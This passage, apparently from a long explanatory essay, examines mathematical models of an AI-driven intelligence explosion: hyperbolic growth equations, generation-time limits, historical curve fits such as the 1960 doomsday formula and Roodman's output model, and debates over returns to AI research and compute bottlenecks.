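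How much the inventions bunch depends partly on the scale. If they arrive when A reaches 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, they bunch even under steady exponential growth. The step from 10 to 20 takes 6.9 years, and the step from 90 to 100 takes about one. Researchers have no agreed scale for intelligence that would settle which spacing is natural. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. An Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other, so the programs' strength has grown roughly exponentially.

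Changing the scale in this way does not remove an infinity. If A becomes infinite in year 20, so does its logarithm. But some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. A machine that fails once in a hundred tasks is 99 per cent reliable, and one that fails once in a thousand is 99.9 per cent. If it stops failing, the average number of tasks between failures is infinite, but its reliability is only 100 per cent.

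Ord thinks this could happen with the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in METR's test, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

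The exponent r gives a sharp choice between exponential growth and infinity, but only because the standard equation uses a power of A. Ord replaces the power with any function f(A), so that A improves at a rate of f(A) per year. A small gain dA then takes dA/f(A) years, and adding up these times gives the total time from the starting level to infinity:

time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A)

If this integral is finite, A becomes infinite after that length of time, provided that f(A) never falls to zero on the way. If the integral grows without limit, A never becomes infinite. In the example with r = 1.5, the integral is 20 years. Under steady exponential growth, every doubling takes 6.9 years, so infinitely many doublings would take forever.

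Some functions make A grow faster than exponentially, with ever-shorter doubling times, but keep it finite at every date. The simplest is A log A, which makes the percentage growth rate proportional to the logarithm of A. Suppose growth again starts at 10 per cent a year, and this rate itself grows by 10 per cent a year. After 20 years the growth rate is 74 per cent and A has risen about 600-fold. After 40 years A doubles about every six and a half weeks.

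This curve stays ahead of the r = 1.5 curve for more than 18 of the first 20 years, although only the r = 1.5 curve reaches infinity. Whether a model reaches infinity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it grows in the years before.

A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another. Ord found that Kurzweil, the author most associated with the technological singularity, had made much the same suggestion in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil had argued that the value of a network to each user grows with the logarithm of its size. He also found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge, so he preferred an equation without a mathematical singularity.

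This is a narrow case. Squaring the logarithm in A log A is enough to make growth reach infinity in finite time, and fairly mild diminishing returns would slow it to exponential or below. But the case matters for interpreting measurements. Suppose a measure of AI grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Someone who knew only the standard equation would conclude that r was above 1 and that the measure would reach infinity. If the growth rate simply continues to rise by ten percentage points a month, it never does. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth will reach infinity without strong assumptions about how the curve continues.

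### How long does one round take?

The standard equation also assumes that any improvement in AI speeds up research at once. In practice, someone has to design, build and start using the better system first. Ord argues that modellers have neglected generation time, which is how long one round of the self-improvement loop takes. Generation time might be seconds for an AI that rewrites the software tools around itself, months for one that improves how developers train its successor, and decades for one that helps replace today's chip-making machines.

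If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is finite on that date, however large the gains. A can become infinite by some date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough that all the rounds together take a finite time. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, continued in the same pattern, have no finite total, so even huge gains in each round would not make A infinite by any date. Rounds that each take half as long as the last, like the doublings of computer speed in the example from Chalmers, have a finite total, and adding just 1 to A in every round is then enough to make it infinite.

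Ord proves that such a loop reaches infinity if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains add up without limit.

Shrinking doubling times are not enough to make progress reach infinity in a finite time. If every round takes a year but multiplies A by 2, then by 4, then by 16, and so on, the doubling time falls toward zero, yet A is still finite at the end of every year. This matters because it is easier to measure how quickly a system's capability doubles than to identify one round of the loop that improves it. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

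With a minimum generation time, A never reaches infinity in the r = 1.5 example. The thirteenth doubling takes 1.1 months, and the fourteenth would take 0.8. If each doubling is one round of the loop and no round can take less than a month, the limit takes effect at the fourteenth doubling, about two and a half months before A would have reached infinity. A is then 8,192 times its starting value. From then on it doubles once a month, which is ordinary exponential growth of about 4,000-fold a year. A year later, A is more than 30 million times its starting value.

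A minimum of one month therefore changes nothing until very late. A minimum of one year would take effect from the seventh doubling, in the middle of year 18, when A is only 64. After that, A would double once a year. For a forecaster, how short the rounds can get therefore matters more than whether they can shrink to zero.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a similar result for a continuous model. If each improvement in AI reaches the research workforce only after a fixed delay, A never becomes infinite, however short the delay. When the exponent is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential. With a delay of three months and an exponent of 1.39, which they use only as an illustration, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof assumes that all the feedback is delayed, so it doesn't cover a system in which some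 improvements take effect at once.

### What economists mean by a growth explosion

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every moment. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. A log A growth is therefore Type I, and the r = 1.5 curve is Type II.

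They think Kurzweil expects Type I, which fits his insistence that growth stays finite. They also think Vinge appears to predict Type II, but this is doubtful because, as Sandberg points out, Vinge's 1993 paper contains no quantitative model.

In their models, Type I might come about if machines can do all the work of producing goods and technology keeps improving, because the economy's growth rate then rises with the level of technology. Type II might come about if machines can also do all the research, because more output then buys more machines, which do more research, which raises output again.

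Full automation isn't always necessary. If machines in some tasks can make up reasonably well for a shortage of people in others, automating half the tasks in both production and research can be enough, depending on how strongly new ideas raise output. Jones has since marked one step of the proof as wrong and credited Philip Trammell with a correct one. But if every task is essential and a poor substitute for the others, the tasks that still need people limit overall growth.

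The same problem can arise even when machines do everything. Suppose one worker in ten does a job that no technology can improve, and every product needs that job. Infinite productivity elsewhere would free the other nine to do it too, so output would rise tenfold and no further. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants, constrained by the laws of thermodynamics, have improved only modestly. Economic growth has not accelerated over that period. Even an infinitely intelligent AI might therefore not make economic output infinite, unless it could also find ways around the physical limits.

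Other economists classify growth differently. Davidson and colleagues, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), call growth explosive if it is faster than exponential, which covers both types. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2023), list both types alongside milder possibilities, including a permanent rise in the growth rate like that of the Industrial Revolution.

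These definitions depend on growth in the very long run, so they can mislead over a few decades. An economy that sped up until it doubled every month, and then kept that pace, would be neither Type I nor Type II. It would be grouped with the Industrial Revolution, which raised growth from almost nothing to just over 2 per cent a year, even though people living through monthly doubling would surely call it an explosion.

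### Why use an equation that ends in infinity?

Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes A will really become infinite. Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" and says that few people, if any, find the one involving infinite progress plausible. Modellers use such equations because they might be accurate until some limit stops the acceleration. Similarly, biologists describe bacteria in a dish as growing exponentially, although they don't expect the growth to continue indefinitely.

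Physicists are used to theories that produce infinities, such as Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity. Sandberg notes that the infinities show where these theories stop applying. He recommends judging a growth model by how well it fits the past and present instead of by what it does when it reaches infinity.

Sandberg describes a 2007 paper in which the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen argued that a plausible equation for knowledge must never reach infinity at a finite date in the future, or zero at a finite date in the past. Only exponential growth, where the exponent is exactly 1, meets both conditions. Exponents above 1 lead to infinity at a finite future date, while exponents below 1 imply zero knowledge at a finite past date. For example, the curve for r = 0.5 in the table, run backwards, reaches zero 20 years before the start.

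Sandberg replies that there is no reason to demand that a simple equation hold for all time. For forecasting, he is surely right, because the test would rule out even a temporary acceleration, whatever the evidence.

Whether a model's progress reaches infinity may matter little to a forecast, as a recent example shows. Li and colleagues discuss a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* In the paper's illustration, the first doubling of AI software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. Nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement, take about 17 months. The infinitely many doublings after that would take less than two more months. Chan and colleagues treat infinite progress as the point where the model breaks down, and their illustration stops before it.

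The date when A becomes infinite is still useful as an upper limit on when superintelligence arrives. If A passes every finite level before year 20, it must also pass whatever level counts as superintelligence before then. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, gives this as a reason to define the singularity as the moment when A becomes infinite, because it avoids having to agree on how clever a superintelligence must be.

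His model is also an example of a choke point. AI improves exponentially while people design it. Once it matches its human designers, it takes over the design work, and r becomes 2. If people are now 100 times as capable as AI, and AI doubles every 18 months, it takes 10 years to catch up and only 2.2 more to become infinite. If people's lead were 100,000 times larger, the takeover would come about 25 years later, but AI would still become infinite 2.2 years after it.

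The short gap comes from setting r at 2. If r were 1.1, with AI growing at the same rate when it took over, the gap would be about 22 years. Kendiukhov measures AI by processor speed, and that measure gives no reason to prefer an exponent of 2 to one of 1.1.

The gap can also depend on money. Sandberg describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, that begins when machines reach roughly human ability. The machines join the community of computer scientists and help make computing power cheaper, so the same spending buys more machines. At one level of spending, the community becomes infinite in 4.6 years. At a hundredth of that spending, it takes 21.5 years.

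Chance would make any such date uncertain, and much more so if progress came from a few big breakthroughs rather than many small ones. Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random times, using the same exponent of 1.39 and a starting growth rate equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months. If each idea raises A by 1 per cent, nine times out of ten A becomes infinite between 15.5 and 17.9 months from the start. If each idea doubles A, that range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months.

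Uncertainty about the exponent matters more in the long run. Li and colleagues also try a wide range of exponents based on one published estimate. Among the cases that reach infinity, half do so within about 17 months, but 7 per cent take more than ten years, a long tail that the median date alone leaves out.

### Crowding without a singularity

Many milestones can fall within a few years without a true singularity. In the table below, every curve starts with growth of 10 per cent a year, and each completed doubling counts as a milestone.

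| Growth of A | Doublings by year 15 | Doublings from year 15 to year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 2 | 0 |
| A log A | 5 | 4 |
| r = 1.5, no limits | 4 | Infinitely many |
| r = 1.5, no doubling shorter than a month | 4 | 11 |
| r = 1.5, progress stops after ten doublings | 4 | 6 |

Only the third curve reaches infinity, but milestones crowd together on the other two as well. A historian with records of those five years would find an unusual number of inventions in all three cases.

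The crowding depends on where progress stops. If A could never rise above 4, it would reach that level in year 10, after only two doublings, and there would be no crowding. Ord lists several possible causes of such a ceiling. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have limits well below what physics allows, and AI may lack data on skills that people rarely write down. He warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself.

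Ord thinks progress may well reach the limit on generation time before it reaches any ceiling. In that case, human research would first produce exponential growth. As AI took over, generations would get shorter and growth would be faster than exponential. Once generations could get no shorter, growth would become exponential again, but much faster than at first, and would then level off as A approached its ceiling. An equation that ends in infinity would describe only the phase in which generations were getting shorter.

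Even that phase isn't strictly necessary. If AI made research ten times as fast and then never sped it up again, people would see a decade of progress every year. The curve would have the same shape as before, but Ord thinks that pace alone could be dangerous.

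## Does history show a trend toward a singularity?

Several researchers have fitted equations of this kind to historical data. If population, economic output or the pace of invention has followed a hyperbolic curve for thousands of years, that curve reaches infinity on a specific date. The most famous of these dates was Friday, 13 November 2026. It has passed, and the world population at the time was a little over eight billion.

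### The doomsday formula

The date came from a paper that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published in *Science* in 1960. Fruit flies in a bottle multiply more slowly as they get crowded, because they compete for food. The three researchers suggested that people might do the reverse. People can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted this curve to them:

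population = 179 billion / T^0.99

T is the number of years left until "doomsday", when population becomes infinite. The fit put doomsday at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, give or take 5.5 years. Because the exponent is close to 1, population is almost proportional to 1/T, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time. In the standard equation, r would be about 2.

The curve fitted well, with a typical error of about 7 per cent. The researchers calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence of his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They trusted their own date partly because it lay only 4 per cent beyond their last observation, measured in years. But on their curve, population had doubled about five times between the year 1 and 1958, and would have to double infinitely many more times before doomsday.

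It is hard to tell how serious the doomsday paper was. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presented its equations as earnest scholarship, while the researcher David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), took its Friday the 13th date as a sign of a joke. The doomsday paper did seriously recommend cutting the birth rate by about half.

The table compares the formula with the actual population, in billions.

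| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

For more than thirty years, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, noted that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. Soon afterwards, the formula's prediction exceeded the actual population.

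The trend had broken much earlier. Roodman points out that population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. Under the formula, growth would have kept rising, from 1.7 per cent in 1968 to 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 14 per cent in 2020. Population stayed ahead of the formula's projection for so long only because it had built up a lead. In 1987, about ten years after growth had fallen below the formula's rate, anyone who checked the totals would still have thought the formula was doing well.

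The failed forecast shows that population did not stay on its old curve. For most of history, better ways of growing wheat or raising sheep led to more people. That stopped in the last century, when people in richer societies began having fewer children. Larger populations may still produce more ideas than small ones, and the failure doesn't affect Good's loop, which doesn't involve births. It does show that a trend can change within ten years even after a curve has fit it closely for two thousand.

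### Population, growth modes and output

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave the population curve a better theoretical basis. In his model, more people have more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once. As long as most people live near subsistence, better technology supports a larger population instead of a richer one, which then has still more ideas. Kremer measured how the growth rate rose with population, using population estimates going back a million years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that one of Kremer's estimates corresponds to an r of about 2.2.

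Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the larger regions, which could support more people from the start, had denser populations and more advanced technology. This is better evidence for the link between population size and new ideas than a good fit to a curve, because it compares separate histories. It doesn't show that the acceleration will continue once rising prosperity no longer leads people to have more children.

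Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes the same history as a series of growth modes, each an ordinary exponential. The economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth was therefore about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Another speedup of similar size would produce an economy that doubled about every two weeks.

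Each mode also multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next one took over. By Roodman's figures, output in 2019 was about 100 times its level in 1820. If the industrial mode started around 1820, it has one or two doublings left, so a new mode might appear this century.

Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" this. The evidence is weak because three modes provide only two steps from which to estimate the size of a third. The 6.3-year doubling time also comes from the fitted curve, and the world economy has never doubled that fast. The fastest doubling listed in the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* took 15 years. But Hanson's forecast has one advantage over the doomsday formula. It allows long periods of steady growth between steps, so two centuries of fairly steady growth don't count against it.

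Roodman made the most careful attempt to fit a single accelerating curve to world output, which he considered a better measure of the capacity to innovate than population. His main series starts in 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, a total of $1.6 billion, and ends in 2019 with $74 trillion. His equation includes random shocks with lasting effects, so a plague or a lucky invention can shift everything after it by centuries. He hoped the shocks would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable.

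Roodman estimated r at 1.55. The median date on which output becomes infinite was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 2031 to 2063, and the estimated chance that it never does was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. These odds assume the equation is correct, and Roodman did not believe that output would become infinite. He read the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could either collapse or shoot up, perhaps because of AI.

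There are good reasons to distrust the equation. When Roodman added estimates going back a million years, the date moved to 2041, and when he also used yearly figures after 1950 instead of one per decade, it moved to 2060. That last version also implied a 98 per cent chance that our ancestors would dwindle away without growth ever taking off. Fitting the equation to population alone gave a date of 2175. It fitted output per person so badly that, in the typical simulated history, output per person became infinite before 6600 BCE.

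Roodman also tested the equation by fitting it only to the data before a given year and comparing its forecast with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near or above the top of the predicted range, and since 1990 it has been near the bottom. The Industrial Revolution therefore looks like a break in the trend, as in Hanson's account, and so does recent growth.

Successive doublings of world output since the year 1 took roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, according to *Hyperbolic growth*. The last doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer. Income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* acknowledges this but argues that AI might change it.

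*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* offers one explanation for why growth stopped accelerating. If ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires a growing population. Growth accelerates only if extra output leads to extra people, which no longer happens. Roodman was less sure. American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, yet income per person grew at a steady pace throughout. He thought the steady growth might be a pause lasting a century or so. The fall in births is the more convincing explanation for the world as a whole, because its timing fits, but it doesn't explain the American record.

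### Lists of milestones

Kurzweil's best-known charts use events instead of people or money. He took 15 lists of turning points in the history of life and technology, from sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. For each event, he plotted how long ago it happened against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down toward the present, as the gaps between events shrink from billions of years to decades.

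*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) offers a mechanism for this pattern. If new things come from combining old ones, each new element nearly doubles the number of possible combinations, so milestones arrive faster and faster. The paper fits the resulting equation to two lists of milestones. The first has 27 entries, from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet, and gives a singularity in about 2058, with an error of 18 years. The second has 20 entries, from the origin of life to the fall of communism, and gives 2016, nine years before the paper came out. Earlier fits to the same two lists gave 2029 and 2027.

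The 2058 date also seems to be based on a dating error. The list puts the discovery of DNA's structure and the invention of the transistor 50 years before 2020, but both happened around 1950. Whoever compiled the list was probably counting back from 2000. Moving every entry 20 years earlier would move the singularity to about 2038.

Bellina and colleagues put little trust in these dates. Because milestones arrive one at a time, the researchers also ran the equation in separate steps, and the infinity disappeared. This version put the next milestone in 2045 and the one after that in about 2065, continuing past the supposed singularity. They also found that combining old elements need not lead to an infinity. The number of American patents has grown only exponentially since 1900, which the same mechanism can explain if the number of technological categories grows steadily.

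Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had compiled the longer list, and his conclusion was the opposite of Kurzweil's. In 2002 he compared an exponential with an S-curve, which rises like an exponential at first and then levels off, and he preferred the S-curve. It implied that change had already reached its fastest pace and that milestones would get further apart. He later argued that the singularity cannot happen, because growth in a finite world slows down before it explodes. This is a fair objection to extending the line indefinitely, but the early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that the milestones alone can't show when the slowing starts.

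A more basic problem is that the pattern may depend on who chooses the milestones. In 2006 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose own list converged on about 2040, suggested that the pattern might come from the way people remember. Individuals and societies may give equal room in memory to the last ten years, the ninety before them, and the nine hundred before those. Any list made this way would show events crowding toward the date it was made, so a scholar in 1500 would have found history converging on about 1500.

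The 27 milestones fit this suggestion well. There are three between 100 and 1,000 years ago, three between 1,000 and 10,000, and three between 10,000 and 100,000. The next five tenfold stretches, which go back to 10 billion years ago, contain four, two, three, three and three. A real acceleration would produce the same counts, so we can't use the chart to decide between the two explanations. Population and output are better evidence because nobody chooses which people or goods to remember, although the ancient figures are rough.

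### Fitting curves to AI

Data on AI cover a much shorter period, but researchers can count recent developments more reliably. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, counted notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and modelled them as three S-curves, one for each wave of enthusiasm about AI. In their model, the third wave grows fastest in about 2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough starts another. They concluded that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future, although the number of notable systems in their model still roughly doubles between 2023 and 2040.

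The fit was almost perfect, but a running total can only go up, and a smooth curve with ten adjustable numbers will usually follow it closely. A rival formula from the study of financial bubbles, which builds up to a critical date, explained 99.95 per cent of the variation, against 99.96 per cent for the three S-curves. The peak in 2024 also falls just after the data end, so the slowdown was predicted rather than observed. And counting systems or papers doesn't measure what AI can do, since a system that could replace a research laboratory would add only one to the count.

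Pedersen's half-joking *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) used five measures: scores on a test of general knowledge called MMLU, the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code written with AI, and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. For each measure, Pedersen fitted hyperbolas that reach infinity at different dates and looked for the date that gave the best fit.

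Only the number of papers had a best-fit date, a Tuesday in 2034. The other measures rose in roughly straight lines, and a hyperbola looks almost straight if it reaches infinity far in the future. Their fit therefore kept improving as the date moved later, so the search returned the last date it allowed. Pedersen concluded that machines were improving steadily while people's excitement about them was accelerating.

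The joke makes a good point about method, but the conclusion about machines is too strong. A test score and a share of code can't go above 100 per cent, so neither could grow to infinity. The code series had only two data points, and a hyperbola can fit any two points exactly. Pedersen also took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar, and a straight line on that scale means exponential growth.

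### Why the dates keep moving

Here are the main dates side by side.

| Data | Fitted by | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| World population to 1958 | von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | 2026 |
| World population to 2020 | Bellina and colleagues | 2084 |
| World population to 2019 | Roodman | 2175 |
| World output to 2000 | Roodman | 2031 |
| World output to 2019 | Roodman | 2047 |
| World output to 2018 | Bellina and colleagues | 2048 |
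| 27 milestones | Bellina and colleagues | 2058 |
| 20 milestones | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 |
| AI papers on emergence | Pedersen | 2034 |

In the standard equation, the time left until the singularity is 1 / ((r − 1) × the current growth rate). If growth stays at 3 per cent a year and nobody revises r, the time left stays the same, so the predicted date gets one year later every year. Something close to this has happened. Roodman's method gave 2031 with data up to 2000, and adding 19 more years of data moved the date 16 years later, to 2047.

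World output has recently grown more slowly than Roodman's curve implies. With an r of 1.55, the same formula gives an infinity in 2047 only if output was growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. Output had grown by about 3.7 per cent a year since 2000, and using that rate with the same r moves the date to about 2069.

Old data do little to determine the date. Moving doomsday from 2026 to 2050 puts it only about 2 per cent further from the year 1000, while estimates of population that long ago could be wrong by half. Most of the information about the date therefore comes from the last few data points, which a fall in births or a financial crisis can pull away from the curve. A different exponent can compensate for a different date. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the population formula, and a doomsday around 2100 with a slightly higher exponent also fits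 reasonably well.

Many of the dates fall in the middle of this century, and Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* arrives at about 2040 by a different method. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If growth is between 2 and 4 per cent a year and r is between 1.5 and 2, the formula always reaches infinity in 25 to 100 years. Analysts who fit hyperbolas to recent growth will therefore tend to get similar dates whether or not the hyperbola is right.

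### Does the choke point need a trend?

Neither perfectly steady growth since the Stone Age nor an exact fit to every hyperbola in the table would settle whether the choke-point idea is true. MacAskill and Moorhouse based their "century in a decade" on recent growth in AI research effort, and Amodei based his on how discoveries happen in biology. Neither argument uses a date from a long-run curve.

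The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also avoids the word "singularity", takes this view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He opens the book with the history of economic growth, including Hanson's modes, but writes that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously need not rest on fitting curves or extrapolating past growth.

Still, growth has sped up enormously at least twice, so forecasters shouldn't treat 2 or 3 per cent a year as fixed. And if Kremer was right about what drove the long acceleration, AI that could do research might restart it, with computers taking the place of extra people.

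## Is AI speeding up its own development enough?

AI that does research will restart the old acceleration only if each improvement in AI adds more to research than the next improvement requires. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) doubts that anyone has shown that this happens. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that other writers expect afterwards.

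### How much growth does an explosion need?

Thorstad argues against a strong version of Good's idea, in which machines improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. At 2 per cent growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even doubling every two years would take 20 years. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a much faster model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

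Fast progress today is weak evidence for an explosion in AI capabilities, because accelerating growth would have to last through several tenfold increases. World population grew faster and faster for centuries and then slowed. Thorstad therefore puts the burden of proof on people who expect an explosion. He thinks their claim starts with a low probability, and that showing such growth is physically possible does little to raise it.

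This is a fair demand of the strong version. It has less force against the choke-point idea, since a century of progress in a decade doesn't require a machine a thousand times more intelligent than a person. Thorstad sets aside some weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. By Hanson's figures, the world economy has twice sped up more than a hundredfold, so the chance of another large speed-up may be low but not tiny.

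Thorstad also finds the two best-known philosophical defences too weak. Chalmers relied on the idea that a more intelligent designer can build a proportionately more intelligent successor, and pointed out how much more Alan Turing could design than an average person. But that comparison covers a narrow range of ability in a field that had only just begun, so it can't show that the hundredth generation of machines would gain as much as the second.

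Bostrom defined the speed of improvement as the effort and skill going into the work divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. Effort and skill grow once AI does the work, but whether improvement speeds up also depends on recalcitrance. Bostrom mostly described ways recalcitrance might stay low, for example if a single missing insight were holding AI back. Thorstad wants evidence that it would stay low.

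### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Research tends to get less productive as a field matures, and Thorstad gives several examples. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Chip makers sustained Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only by adding people and money as the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold.

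The chip figures can also support the other side. If capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over that period, while the research effort needed to keep pace rose 18-fold. Each doubling took only about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If every doubling of capacity had also doubled the number of researchers, as it might when the researchers are computer programs, research effort would have grown much faster than the amount needed.

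Chips are a generous example, because new ones need factories that take years to build. Many forecasters also expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s, if it hadn't already. A chip with twice the capacity doesn't necessarily make a researcher twice as good. Doubling every two years for half a century multiplies capacity about 33 million times, and Thorstad reasonably asks in what sense machines could have become that much more intelligent.

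Still, the example shows that ideas can get harder to find without stopping the loop. The outcome depends on the return to research, which is the growth rate of a technology divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. For chips, 21 doublings of capacity took about four doublings of effort, so the return was about 5. In the labour explosion that Ord described, where AI researchers multiply as software gets more efficient, progress speeds up if the return is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

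Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated returns for several kinds of software in *Estimating idea production* (2024). Their values fell on both sides of 1, with wide uncertainty. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied similar estimates to AI and thought the return might well be high enough to cause such an explosion.

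*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that both studies found that past discoveries alone don't make software progress accelerate. Acceleration needs a further loop, such as better software supplying more AI researchers. The forum post *An apple picking model for AI R&D* adds that Eth and Davidson's explosion depends on AI taking over the research completely. If people still have to do some of it, a high return may not be enough to cause an explosion.

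### What else does AI research need?

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks still applies even if the return to research is high. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing power needed for that step, training would still require half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can improve the other step.

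Computing power for experiments is the most obvious bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If the number of AI researchers doubled and the number of chips didn't, many of the new researchers would have to wait for chips.

How much this matters depends on whether clever thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this question using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the first of their two models, researchers and computing power were good substitutes, but in the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, each was of little use without the other.

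Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could settle this by giving randomly chosen teams extra staff or computing power. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Better algorithms might also be useless without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and others which found that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale, about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier against 1.5-fold for small models. They illustrate the extreme case with this formula, in which A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training:

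capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. Automated research could then keep producing better algorithms with no benefit until someone built bigger data centres. The real limit is surely less strict, but it would weaken the loop in the same way.

### The loop and its elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues try to combine all of this into one test. They ask when AI would have a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep getting faster even if outside inputs such as staff and training compute stopped growing. This condition is weaker than growth to infinity but stronger than the claim that AI helps with AI research, which almost nobody now disputes.

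The test uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. If 1 per cent more staff produces 0.5 per cent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to staff is 0.5.

The main loop has three steps: better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI contributes more to research, and more research improves the algorithms faster. Multiplying the elasticities along the loop gives its strength. For example, if algorithms that are 1 per cent more efficient make AI 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of capability speeds up discovery by 0.3 per cent, the loop's strength is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

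Past discoveries also affect new ones directly, by providing better tools and by using up the easy ideas. If the elasticity of this direct effect is 0.5, the total is 1.1. A total above 1 means that progress speeds up by itself, much like an exponent above 1 in the standard equation. If each 1 per cent of capability sped up discovery by only 0.2 per cent, the total would be 0.9 and progress would gradually slow. The total can also change from year to year, so self-sustaining acceleration may not last.

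### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

To apply the test, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three numbers whose product must be greater than 1: the return to research, the gain in research productivity per unit of AI capability, and the response of capability to better algorithms.

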